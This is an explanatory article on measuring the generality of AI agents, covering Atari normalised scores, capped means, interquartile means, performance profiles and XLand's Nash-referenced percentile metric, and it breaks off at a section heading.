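# Metrics for the Generality of AI Agents

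## What a measure of generality has to decide

The generality of an AI agent is the range of different tasks that it can do to some required standard. An agent is a program that acts step by step in pursuit of a goal, such as winning a game or steering a robot. Researchers measure generality to compare agents and to tell whether a new agent is better all round or has only improved at one thing. An agent can be highly skilled at one task without being general. AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind, is superhuman at Go but, as *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) notes, not competent at anything else.

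Researchers have not settled on one scale. Morris and colleagues (2023), whose scheme is often the starting point for later work, rate systems by their performance relative to people and classify them as narrow or general. A general system is "Competent" if it performs at the level of the median skilled adult on most tasks. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) considers how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to the split between narrow and general and proposed five levels instead. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that evaluation should be based on generality rather than intelligence, because intelligence has no stable definition, while the breadth and reliability of performance can be measured.

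These approaches can give different results for the same agent. A program that does a thousand tasks badly looks general only if the required level of performance is low. So a claim about generality means little until someone has specified the tasks and the required level of performance.

### Agents, tasks and returns

Many of the metrics come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error. The Atari 2600 game Freeway illustrates its basic terms. In Freeway, a chicken earns a point each time it crosses a road full of cars. The agent is the program that plays the game. At each step, it receives an observation (the picture on the screen) and chooses an action (one of 18 joystick and button inputs). Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. The environment consists of the road, the cars and the scoring, and it returns a number called the reward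 after every action. An episode is one game from start to finish.

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software most researchers use to run such games, and "Atari" has become shorthand for tests that use it. The reward in these tests is typically the change in the game's score from one frame to the next, so in Freeway a crossing gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0. The return is the total reward over the episode, so an agent that gets the chicken across 20 times has a return of 20.

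Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a more general formula, in which later rewards can count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps adds only 0.86 to the sum. Discounting encourages an agent to reach its goal sooner, which is useful in training. Published Atari scores are normally undiscounted sums, with γ = 1.

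A task is an environment together with a rule for reward. What counts as one task varies between tests. In Atari work, each game is one task. XLand is a simulated 3D world in which DeepMind's software generates both the terrain and the multiplayer games. Changing a co-player there is enough to make a different task.

Training means changing the policy, usually by adjusting the weights of a neural network, to increase the return. A high return on a game that the agent trained on is weak evidence of wider ability. The Atari software is deterministic unless researchers add randomness, so the same actions from the same starting point always lead to the same states. An agent could therefore memorize a good sequence of moves and score well without responding to the screen, as Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde point out in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019).

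For this reason testers use held-out tasks, which they keep out of training and use only for testing. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines a zero-shot test as one where the agent gets no training on the test tasks and no data from them beforehand. Its example is Procgen, a suite of games with randomly generated levels. Researchers usually train an agent on 200 fixed levels of a game and then test it on the full range of levels. The gap between training and test performance is not enough to report by itself, because an agent that plays at random in both has a gap of zero.

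New levels of a familiar game are a fairly mild kind of novelty. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) goes further with turn-based puzzle games that have no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to work out what counts as winning.

### The trouble with averaging raw returns

A few of the Atari scores that Toromanoff and colleagues compiled show why averaging an agent's returns across many tasks fails as a measure of generality.

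| Game | Random play | Usual human baseline | World record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.01 | 29.6 | 38 |
| Breakout | 1.5 | 30.5 | 864 |
| Space Invaders | 136 | 1,669 | 621,535 |

Suppose one agent scores 30 on Freeway and 1,600 on Space Invaders, which is about human level on both. Its mean return is 815. A second agent scores 0 on Freeway and 1,700 on Space Invaders, so it ranks higher, with a mean of 850. At record level, Freeway has almost no effect on the mean. A player who held both records would average 310,786.5, and scoring 0 on Freeway would lower that average by only 19 points.

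The full range is wider still. Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, put the highest possible Atari returns at between 10, in Surround, and 89 million, in Video Pinball. One per cent of the Video Pinball figure is more than the Space Invaders record. These weights follow from how many points the original programmers happened to award for hitting a target, and nothing about the games' difficulty or importance justifies them.

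Engineers ran into the same problem in training. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1 so that the same learning settings would work across games. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) points out that an agent trained on these clipped rewards maximises how often it scores rather than how much, and may play quite differently as a result. Clipping would not fix the average score across games either. Some games give rewards at every step and others only after a long stretch of skilled play, so a count of scoring events would still favour the games with frequent rewards.

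The problem also arises outside old video games. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, the first level takes fewer than 5 actions and the sixth takes about 50, so a raw total of actions would mostly reflect the sixth level.

### Four decisions

Anyone who designs a metric of generality has to decide which tasks count and how much weight each gets, what level of performance earns a score of 1 on each task, how to combine the scores, and when to measure the agent.

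The tasks and their weights form the task distribution. Bellemare and colleagues wanted tasks that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to represent something an agent might face in practice, and created by an independent party to avoid experimenter bias. Their test set began with the 381 Atari games that Wikipedia listed at the time. Of these, 123 had their own Wikipedia page and met some practical conditions, such as having a single-player mode, and the team drew 50 at random. A random draw roughly preserves the catalogue's proportions, so if a third of the games are shooters, about a third of the weight goes to shooting. Weighting the tasks equally is also a choice, and not obviously the right one. XLand has too many tasks to test in full, so its designers sampled a few thousand combinations of world and game, skewing the sample to cover features such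 as competitiveness evenly.

A reference score then puts the tasks on a common scale. The general recipe is to pick a low score and a high score for each task and compute

z = (s − low) / (high − low)

where s is the agent's raw score and z its normalised score. An agent that matches the low score gets 0 and one that matches the high score gets 1. Everything hangs on the choice of the two. With random play as the low score, 1,669 points on Space Invaders is worth 1 if the high score is the human baseline, and about 0.0025 if it is the world record.

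Every candidate reference has problems. Bellemare and colleagues tried dividing by the score of a random player, but a random player scores almost nothing on Freeway, so ordinary results there came out in the thousands. Human scores are a more natural reference, and both Atari researchers and the ARC Prize Foundation use them, but people often play without trying to maximise the score, and they bring knowledge from outside the game. Another option is the score of the best agent in the comparison. Scores then always lie between 0 and 1, but the best agent on a game gets a 1 even if every agent plays it badly. XLand uses a similar method, in which the reference is the best mixture of agents trained so far and its designers update it as better agents appear.

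The next choice is the aggregate, the rule that turns many scores into one or a few. Suppose an agent has normalised scores of 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 9 on five tasks. The mean is 2, so someone who saw only that number would think the agent was twice as good as the reference, when it falls short of the reference on four of the five tasks. The median, or middle score, is 0.4. It is much less sensitive to extremes. If the 9 were 0.6, the mean would drop to 0.32 and the median would not change. But the median would also stay at 0.4 if the 0.1 became 0, even though the agent would then fail completely on two tasks instead of one.

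Percentiles extend the median to other ranks. The kth percentile is the score k per cent of the way up the ordered list. For these five scores, the 0th percentile is the lowest, 0, the 25th is 0.1, the 50th is the median, 0.4, the 75th is 0.5 and the 100th is 9. (When a rank falls between two scores, a common convention is to interpolate.) The low percentiles are the most useful for finding failures. A 25th percentile of 0.1 means that the agent scores at least 0.1 on roughly three quarters of the tasks (here, four out of five). A set of percentiles keeps more information than any single number, but it may not identify a best agent, since one agent can lead at the 10th percentile and another at the 50th.

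In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), the paper that introduced XLand, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues considered judging every agent by its worst task but rejected the idea. If even one task is impossible or nearly impossible, every agent scores about 0 and nobody can see any progress. A measure can also fall between the mean and the minimum. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) defines a family of averages with an exponent that controls how far strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. The geometric mean is an example of an average that is stricter than the ordinary mean. For two scores it is the square root of their product, so 0.9 and 0.1 combine to 0.3, where the ordinary mean gives 0.5, and a single zero makes the result zero.

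The last decision is when to measure the agent. An agent may fail a task on its first attempt and succeed on its fifth, or lose its skill at an old game while mastering a new one. A tester can therefore measure performance on the first attempt, over repeated attempts, or over a sequence of tasks, and the three results may differ.

The Atari procedure of Bellemare and colleagues allows long practice on the test games. They tuned their methods on five games and kept the other 50 for testing, but each method still trained on each test game for 5,000 episodes before the 500 that were scored. At up to five minutes an episode, that training could take as much as 17 days of continuous play. The test games were new to the method's designers but not to the trained player that was scored, so the result measures the generality of a way of learning rather than of a single player. ARC-AGI-3 counts every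 action from the first, including those the player uses to find out what the controls do. An agent with a memory can still learn the rules during such a test, without any change to its network's weights.

### Narrow competence

Narrow competence is high ability on a few kinds of task with failure or near-failure on the rest. AlphaGo is an example. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel classify it as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", a grade that Morris and colleagues place just below superhuman, but a higher grade for Go would not make the program any broader. Stooke and colleagues explicitly aimed for their metric to rank broad ability above narrow competence, and most people who use the word "general" would presumably want the same.

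One can therefore test any metric by looking for a narrow agent that would score well on it. An agent that scores 5 on one of five tasks and 0 on the other four has a mean of 1, the same as an agent that matches the reference on every task. The median gives this specialist a 0, but it gives a 1 to an agent that matches the reference on three tasks and fails on two. If the task distribution is full of shooters, an agent that can only shoot would score well. A zero-shot test rules out memorising the games, but a developer may still train an agent on many imitations of them, and the agent may then do well on the test and badly on anything else.

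A metric based only on an agent's worst task gives no specialist a high score, but on a hard enough set of tasks it gives no other agent a high score either. A useful metric has to deny specialists a high score and also score an agent that can do half the tasks higher than one that can do a tenth of them.

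## Atari scores measured against a human player

The human-normalised score is the usual way to compare results across Atari games. It is a normalised score with random play as the low reference and a chosen human player as the high one:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

Many papers print it as a percentage, so that 1 becomes 100%. The usual human scores date from DeepMind's 2015 paper on DQN, the first algorithm to reach human level on a large number of Atari games, and researchers still use them. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, list 1.7 points for random play on Breakout and 30.5 for the human. An agent that scores 300 there gets (300 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or about 10.4. On Crazy Climber, random play earns 10,780.5 and the human 35,829.4, so an agent with 100,000 points gets 89,219.5 / 25,048.9,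 or about 3.6. Its raw score is over 300 times higher on Crazy Climber, but it is further ahead of the human on Breakout. (The random scores vary slightly between papers, which is why Breakout's was 1.5 in the previous section.)

The formula puts games in the same units, but their maximum scores still differ widely. A perfect Pong player wins by 21 points and gets a normalized score of only about 1.2, because the human reference score is already 14.6. The world record on Breakout gives a normalized score of about 30. Improving at Breakout can therefore raise an agent's average much more than improving at Pong.

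### The normalisers in the original Atari paper

Bellemare and colleagues tried several other reference scores before this one became standard. One set came from 37 very simple agents. One agent acted at random, 18 each repeated a single action for the whole game, and another 18 did the same but acted at random 5% of the time. On each game, the worst of the 37 scores defined 0 and the best defined 1, so a learning agent that scored above 1 had beaten all 37.

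They also tried inter-algorithm scores, which run from 0 for the worst agent in the comparison to 1 for the best. This scale prevents any single game from dominating the average, but a high score doesn't always mean good play. On Venture, a learning method called BASS scored 1 although no agent came close to a human's score. With only two agents, the score shows only which one did better on each game.

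The scale based on simple agents has no upper limit, so a single game can dominate the mean. On Zaxxon, the best simple agent scored 2 points, while LSH, a learning method that groups similar-looking screens together, scored 3,365, or roughly 1,700 on the normalised scale. This gave LSH a far higher mean than the four other learning methods, and Bellemare and colleagues attributed its lead entirely to Zaxxon. LSH did not lead on the median. Game by game, it was significantly better than BASS on 17 games and significantly worse on 36.

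Measuring against a human player would have made this outlier less extreme. The team also recorded the scores of a beginner who had never played Atari games and who averaged 820 on Zaxxon. On a human-normalised scale, LSH would have scored about 4.

### From the mean to the number of games above human

After 2015, most papers summarised an agent by the mean or median of its human-normalised scores, usually over a set of 57 games. Both rose quickly, but they hid a recurring pattern of failure. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) reported that MuZero, which plans ahead using a learned model of the game, beat the human on 51 of the 57 games. R2D2, which has a memory and learns from many copies of a game at once, beat the human on 52. Such agents often failed to learn anything on the remaining games.

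Badia and colleagues therefore added the capped score, which counts anything above human level as 1 and anything below random play as 0:

capped score = max(min(human-normalised score, 1), 0)

They also reported the number of games above human level and several low percentiles. Their results for four agents are in per cent, except for the number of games. NGU (Never Give Up) is an agent that rewards itself for reaching unfamiliar situations.

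| Measure | Agent57 | R2D2 | NGU | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4,766 | 4,622 | 3,422 | 5,662 |
| Median | 1,933 | 1,936 | 1,360 | 2,382 |
| Capped mean | 100.0 | 94.3 | 95.1 | 89.9 |
| Games above human | 57 | 52 | 51 | 51 |
| 10th percentile | 184 | 115 | 108 | 76 |
| 5th percentile | 117 | 50 | 64 | 0.03 |

MuZero ranks first by mean and median score but last by capped mean. It scored 27,469% on Beam Rider and about the same as a random player on Venture. An agent with that Beam Rider score and 0% on the other 56 games would have a mean of 482%, nearly five times human level.

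The capped mean and the number of games above human level together show how badly an agent did on the remaining games. MuZero's capped mean of 89.9% over 57 games is equivalent to about 51.25 games at human level. Its 51 successes account for 51 of that, leaving about 0.25 for the other six games, an average of roughly 4% of human level. The same calculation gives R2D2 an average of about 35% on the five games where it fell short, so "failed to learn anything" is a better description of MuZero than of R2D2.

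The agents also failed on different games. R2D2 got the best possible score on Surround, where NGU did about as well as random play. NGU seeks novelty, which helps in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first reward. This hurt its score in Surround, because trapping the opponent ends the round and the chance to see anything new.

DeepMind built Agent57 to beat the human score on all 57 games. Like NGU, on which it builds, it trains a family of 32 policies that differ in how much they explore rather than pursue points, and in how heavily they discount later rewards. NGU used all its policies equally, but Agent57 adds a controller that tracks which policies have recently earned the highest returns and chooses those more often. This allowed the agent to handle Skiing, where the only reward comes at the end of the run and includes a five-second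 penalty for every missed gate. Agent57 passed the human score on 51 games within 5 billion frames of play but needed 78 billion for Skiing, or about 41 years at 60 frames a second.

Skiing was also a hard test because its human reference score is unusually strong. Random play scores −17,098, the human −4,337 and a perfect player −3,272, so even perfect play has a human-normalized score of only 108%.

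Agent57 is general in a limited sense. It is one learning method that uses the same settings for every game, but it learns each game separately, and its score doesn't require an agent trained on Skiing to play Pong well. The amount of training was easier to reduce. *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, by Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), introduced MEME, a successor that passed the human player's score on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play. They too argued that the mean and the median are poor measures of generality because they tend not to reflect an agent's worst games.

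The capped score cannot distinguish an agent that barely beats the human from one that scores fifty times as much. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, objected to it for this reason and recommended reporting both the mean and the median. Fan also noted that developers can raise the median by tuning an agent for the games near the middle of its results. An agent can have a high mean while failing at some games. Go-Explore, designed for games with rare rewards, led the field on the mean even though it could not cope with games such as Breakout and Boxing. For a claim about generality, the capped mean seems the best of these summaries, because it limits how much success on one game can make up for failure on another.

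### Which human?

All of these numbers depend on which human player is used for comparison. On Seaquest, the beginner in the 2012 tests scored 156 and random play scored 108. BASS scored 665, so its human-normalised score would be about 11.6. In the 2015 reference scores, the human gets 42,054.7 and random play gets 88.2, so the same 665 points give a normalised score of 0.014. Test conditions also differed, but most of the change comes from the difference between the two human scores.

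Researchers describe the 2015 player inconsistently. Toromanoff and colleagues call the player's scores a beginner's, while Fan calls them a human average. Toromanoff and colleagues argued that "superhuman" should mean better than the best people, so they put the world records on the usual human-normalised scale. The records had a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%. Rainbow, an agent that combines DQN with six improvements, had a published median of about 200% and a mean of about 800%.

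The mean in that comparison is much less informative than the median. On Video Pinball, the 2015 human scored 17,668 and random play scored 15,721, a gap of under 2,000 points. The record is over 89 million, which gives a normalised score of about 4,600,000%. With so small a gap between human and random play, the normalised score is a poor measure of skill. Based on Toromanoff and colleagues' list of scores, this one game accounts for about 85% of the 99,300% mean, which would be closer to 15,000% without it.

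A world-record-normalised score replaces the human player in the formula with the record holder. Rainbow's published results had a median of 4.2% on this scale, and the agent beat the record on two games. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow under stricter conditions, the median fell to 2.6%. In one of those conditions, the software sometimes repeated the agent's previous action so that the agent could not succeed by memorising a sequence of moves.

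Time limits also matter, because people set many of the records over several hours of play, while most tests stop a game after 5 or 30 minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so its score is roughly proportional to the time allowed. Rainbow beat no records with a 5-minute limit, one with a 30-minute limit and three with no limit. Toromanoff and colleagues wanted to remove the limit and stop a game only after five minutes without a reward. Fan preferred a 30-minute limit, because in games such as Kangaroo an agent can loop indefinitely.

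Fan also proposed the "human world record breakthrough", a count of the games on which an agent at least equals the human world record. This is a harder test than the human baseline, which Agent57 had beaten on every game, and most agents fall short of the record on most games. In the best result Fan reported, a version of GDI from *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (Fan and Xiao, 2022) matched or beat 22 of the 57 records after 200 million frames. Its mean human-normalised score was 9,620%, about twice Agent57's, but its median of 1,146% was lower than Agent57's.

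The number of records broken is a sensible test of whether agents have surpassed the best human players, but a weak test of breadth. An agent that broke 22 records and scored nothing on the other 35 games would get the same 22 as GDI. Averaging the record-normalised scores does not fix this. A few very high scores raise Agent57's mean to 126%, which gives the false impression that it generally outplays the record holders.

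### Chance, and the interquartile mean

Training the same algorithm twice can produce agents of quite different ability, because the network's starting weights and the agent's exploratory moves are partly random. Few teams have the resources for many repeats. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, examined how much this matters on Atari 100k, a test that gives an agent about two hours of play on each of 26 games. Most earlier papers using the test had reported the median human-normalised score from three or five runs.

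The team trained five algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times each on every game. They then repeatedly drew small random sets of these runs to see what a team with only a few runs might have reported. The medians varied widely, and some of the published ones were far too high or too low. DER, for example, may well be better than OTR, although the published figures ranked OTR higher. A reasonably precise median required between 50 and 100 runs.

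The medians were biased as well as noisy, meaning they were wrong on average. Suppose, for example, that an agent always scores 0 on one game and 1 on another, and on a third game scores 2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Its true averages are 0, 1 and 0.5, so the true median is 0.5. A team that trains it once will see a median of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.25. In the real data, SPR's expected median shifted by about 0.03 between 5 runs and 100, while its advantage over a version of DrQ was only 0.08.

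Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean (IQM) instead, which pools the scores from every run on every game, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. If an agent has one run on each of eight games and scores 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.4, 4 and 12, its mean is 2.35, mostly because of the 12. Its IQM is the average of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.4, which is 0.7. The IQM varies less between sets of runs than the median does because it uses half of the scores rather than the middle one or two.

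"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" paired the interquartile mean (IQM) with bootstrap confidence intervals, which estimate how much the result might change if someone repeated the training. For an agent with ten runs per game, the method draws ten of those runs at random for each game, allowing repeats, and recalculates the IQM. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The method works well with ten runs, but with three it makes the interval too narrow. Every redraw uses the same games, so the interval reflects variation between training runs and doesn't indicate how the agent would do on other games.

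The IQM can hide a narrow agent's failures because it drops the lowest quarter of results, which is where those failures fall. If the two zeros in the example became 0.2, the agent would no longer fail completely at anything, but its IQM would still be 0.7. With 57 games, an agent that scored zero on 14 could have the same IQM as one that was merely poor on those 14. MuZero's six failures would all be dropped. The IQM is still stricter than the median, which can stay the same even with zeros on nearly half the games. Agarwal and colleagues chose the IQM mainly to get reliable comparisons from a few runs, which it does well.

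Two of their other tools do reflect the failures. One is the optimality gap, the average amount by which scores fall short of 1, counting any score above 1 as 1. It is 0.45 for the agent in the example and would be 0.40 if the zeros became 0.2. If no score is negative, the gap equals 1 minus the capped mean, so MuZero's capped mean of 89.9% corresponds to a gap of about 0.10. Agarwal and colleagues found that some newer algorithms had a better median or IQM than older ones but a worse optimality gap. The newer algorithms' gains had come on games that algorithms already played well.

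A performance profile is a curve showing the fraction of runs that scored above each possible score τ, which avoids having to choose a single summary. In the example, 75% of runs score above 0.1, and this would rise to 100% if the zeros were 0.2, so the left end of the curve shows complete failures. An agent is better throughout if its curve is always higher, but the curves often cross. IQN, another successor to DQN, had more runs than Rainbow above any threshold of 2 or more, but fewer above lower thresholds.

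### What papers reported in 2026

The scores above are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still use the methods for summarising them. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats human-normalised scores, the IQM and 95% intervals as best practice, and takes its reference scores from the Agent57 paper. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) uses the same combination on Atari 100k, with five runs per game. Its agent, MeanQ-BBF, averages the predictions of five networks. It reached an IQM of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for the single-network agent it builds on, and outscored that agent on 15 of the 26 games.

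Feigenbaum and colleagues avoided the mean because a few easy games, such as Breakout and Boxing, would inflate it. But Atari 100k leaves out games that require advanced exploration or memory, and the interquartile mean (IQM) also drops the lowest quarter of the remaining scores. An IQM near 1 on this test is therefore good evidence that an agent learns fairly accessible games quickly, but only weak evidence of breadth.

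Some papers report several summaries. *NASDAQ* (2026), named after a learning algorithm, gives the mean, median and IQM on Atari 100k. DreamerV3, an agent that learns partly from imagined play, has the highest mean in that comparison, at 1.25 against 0.93 for NASDAQ, despite scoring 0 on Freeway. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports the IQM and the optimality gap over 52 Atari games. The score for each game covers only the best quarter of the settings tried, which makes every method look better than it would with typical settings.

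*Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) tested Wayfarer, an agent that teaches itself reusable skills such as crossing a room, on ten games that Badia and colleagues had chosen for their difficult exploration or long-delayed rewards. The paper reported the median, IQM, mean and optimality gap with 95% intervals. Wayfarer set a new best result among agents that learn from a single stream of play, with the largest gains on games such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

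The choice of reference score can still make results misleading. *ANO* (2026) uses the 2015 human scores where they exist and borrows round numbers for the three games that lack them. For Elevator Action, it sets random play at 0 and human play at 3,000. Toromanoff and colleagues had measured random play at 4,387, under somewhat different conditions. On ANO's scale, a random player with that score would be 46% better than a human.

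Full lists of scores remain the safest way to detect narrow competence. *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports scores on all 57 games for JAT, a generalist agent. JAT gets 7.72 on Boxing and 2.7 on Assault, but 0.02 on Beam Rider, 0.01 on Asteroids and 0 on Bowling. The paper's method, which adjusts the agent during play, raises the Boxing score to 8.33 but doesn't change the scores on Beam Rider and Asteroids.

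*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) reused the scores from the Agent57 paper to compare ways of ranking agents from limited tests. One of these was Nash averaging, which derives the games' weights from an equilibrium. Simple averaging was among the worst methods on the Atari data, though it had done well on artificial data.

*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) dropped the human reference. It tested models that process both images and text, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 20 games and ordered them by their average rank across the games. Each run lasted 30 seconds of game time, so the usual human scores, which come from much longer games, would not have been comparable. Like inter-algorithm scores, ranks prevent any one game from dominating but depend on which agents take part. They also ignore the size of a win. The comparison included reinforcement learning agents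 for 16 of the games, each trained only on the game it was tested on. These agents came first on 14 games, but their results do not show that any single agent can play many games well.

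## XLand: percentiles and participation

The usual Atari test has 57 games, so a reader can check every score to see where an agent fails. XLand, DeepMind's simulated 3D world, has far too many tasks for that, and its designers did not have a human score for each one. Stooke and colleagues therefore designed a metric that takes its reference scores from other agents and summarizes each agent by the lower half of its results.

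### Worlds, games and co-players

An XLand task combines a world, a game and a set of co-players. The world is a landscape of floors and ramps at various heights, with coloured cubes, pyramids, spheres and slabs on it. The game gives each of the two or three players a goal. The co-players are the programs that control every player except the agent under test. The software can generate more than 10¹⁶ different landscapes of 9 by 9 tiles alone.

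Every goal is a statement about the state of the world, built from four relations (near, on, seeing and holding) and their opposites. For example, a player might have to hold a purple sphere near a yellow one, or keep an opponent in view. An episode lasts 900 time steps, or two minutes in real time. A player gets a reward of 1 at each step when its goal is true and 0 otherwise, so its undiscounted return is the number of steps when the goal was true. The agent knows its own goal but not those of the other players. It can't see its reward during play, so it has to work out from its observations whether it has succeeded.

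Although every task uses the same reward rule, the best possible return varies a lot. A player that has to be near a purple sphere and starts next to it can earn close to 900 by standing still. If the sphere is out of sight on a higher floor, even a perfect player will spend many steps getting there. The best possible return also depends on the other players. In hide and seek, the seeker earns a point whenever it sees the hider and the hider earns one otherwise, so their returns always add up to 900, and how well a perfect seeker could do depends on who is hiding. For most tasks, nobody knows the best possible return.

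### Three aims

Stooke and colleagues wanted a generally capable agent to fail completely on as few tasks as possible and to be competent on as many as possible. They also preferred broad ability to narrow competence.

The mean return does not serve these aims, because tasks with high achievable returns dominate it. Normalizing returns by a reference score for each task would fix that, but the mean could still hide failures. An agent that scores 1 on 97% of tasks and 0 on the rest has the same mean as an agent that scores 0.97 on every task. There is also no natural way to weight the tasks, since there is no particular mix of XLand tasks that the agent will eventually have to do. Judging agents by their worst task fails too, because one impossible task gives every agent a zero.

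The aims don't always determine which of two agents is better, because one may fail completely on fewer tasks while the other is competent on more. The team concluded that no single number could express all three aims, so it described each agent with a list of numbers.

### From returns to percentiles

The calculation starts with one agent and one goal. It averages the agent's return over many worlds, and it does this for each choice of co-players and co-player goals. The lowest of these averages is the agent's worst-case performance:

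performance = lowest average return over all co-players and their goals

If an agent gathers objects easily when alone but loses them to a co-player that steals, it gets the score it earns against that co-player. The metric averages scores across worlds instead of taking the lowest, so an agent that gets stuck in a few landscapes still receives some credit.

The reference score is the Nash value of the goal. Suppose one side chooses an agent from a population to maximize the agent's return, and the other chooses the co-players to minimize it. Each side may choose at random, with any probabilities. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The Nash value is the average return at equilibrium, which is also the highest average return the first side can guarantee.

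A small made-up example has two agents, A and B, and two co-players, X and Y.

| Choice of agent | Return against X | Return against Y | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| B | 300 | 500 | 300 |
| A one time in three, otherwise B | 400 | 400 | 400 |

Using A more often would lower the return against Y, and using B more often would lower the return against X. The mixture in the last row is therefore the best available, and the Nash value is 400. Dividing by it gives the normalised score:

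normalised score = performance / Nash value

Agent A gets 200 / 400 = 0.5 and agent B gets 300 / 400 = 0.75. The low reference for these normalised scores is zero reward, whereas on Atari it is random play, so an agent that earns some reward by chance scores above 0. If no agent in the population can earn any reward, the divisor is zero and the score is undefined.

The reference moves when the population changes. Suppose that training produces a third agent, C, that earns 500 against both X and Y. The Nash value rises to 500, and the scores of A and B drop to 0.4 and 0.6 although neither agent has changed. New agents also join the population as co-players, and a strong new opponent can lower the return that anyone is able to guarantee. Stooke and colleagues accepted a moving reference because they had no perfect player to measure against. Their best estimate of what was achievable came from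 the agents they had trained so far. (Nash averaging, the subject of the next section, uses an equilibrium to set the weights of the tasks. Here the equilibrium only sets the reference score for each game.)

The last step sorts the agent's normalised scores and records every whole percentile from the 0th, its lowest score, to the 50th, its median, giving 51 numbers. The percentiles also show the agent's participation, the share of tasks on which it earns any reward. If the 5th percentile is the first one above zero, the agent participates in about 95% of tasks.

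The list gives the same kind of curve as the performance profiles that Agarwal and colleagues recommended, but with the axes swapped and the curve cut off at the median.

One agent counts as better than another if it is at least equal at all 51 percentiles and higher at one or more, which is known as Pareto dominance. *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a similar comparison for whole curves, in which one method "stochastically dominates" another if its curve is on the better side throughout. DeepMind's announcement of the XLand work, *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021), states the rule more strictly and requires the better agent to be ahead at all percentiles. Under that version, no agent could be better than another on a test with impossible tasks, because every agent would have a 0th percentile of zero.

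### What the rule does to specialists

A generalist that scores 0.3 on every task ranks above a specialist that scores 1 on 45% of tasks and 0 on the rest, even though the specialist has the higher mean (0.45 against 0.3). This is because the specialist's 51 percentiles are all zero, the same as those of an agent that never earns a reward.

A specialist that can do 60% of the tasks has percentiles of 0 up to about the 40th and 1 from there to the 50th. It is behind the generalist on the low percentiles and ahead on the high ones, so the rule ranks neither above the other. This satisfies the third aim only in part.

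Pairs like this are likely to be common, because an agent can't rank above another if it falls behind at any of 51 points. A slight weakness at the 3rd percentile is enough to cancel a large lead everywhere else, because the method doesn't define how much success on one part of the test makes up for failure on another.

Because the metric stops at the median, it also ignores how well an agent does on its best tasks. If two agents have the same scores up to the median, and one scores 0.8 on all the remaining tasks while the other scores 1, the metric treats them as equal. This seems reasonable for measuring breadth, but it makes the metric unsuitable for finding the most skilled agent.

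### The test set

For the test set, the team sorted games into groups by competitiveness and balance and took an equal number from each group. Picking games at random would have left large gaps, since random generation almost never produces a fully competitive game. Within each group, they took equal numbers of games at each level of complexity, which they measured by the number of alternative ways to meet a goal and the number of relations involved.

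Competitiveness is the share of rewarding situations in which some players get a reward and others don't. Suppose one player has to hold a yellow sphere and the other has to be near a yellow pyramid. Each goal may or may not be met, which makes four combinations. At least one player gets a reward in three of them, and only one does in two of those three, so the competitiveness is 2/3. Hide and seek has a competitiveness of 1. Balance measures whether the rules favour one player.

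Most of the worlds came from an earlier training run, in which the landscapes became harder as an agent learned to find an object in them. The team sampled evenly over that run, which gave a mix of easy and difficult terrain. They also added some worlds with features that the run rarely produced, such as central islands and narrow doorways.

The final test set had 1,678 world-game pairs. The team combined each pair with 7 co-players, making 11,746 tasks. One co-player never moved, another acted at random, and the rest were agents from earlier in the project that had trained on simpler tasks. During training, the software rejected any world or game that matched one in the test set, including games that differed only in the colours of the objects. The test was therefore zero-shot, but its tasks came from much the same generator as the training tasks.

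An agent's percentiles depend on the mix of tasks. The mix used here was designed, and it gives fully competitive games far more weight than they would have in a random sample. The percentiles could be quite different on another sample of XLand tasks.

### Five generations of agents

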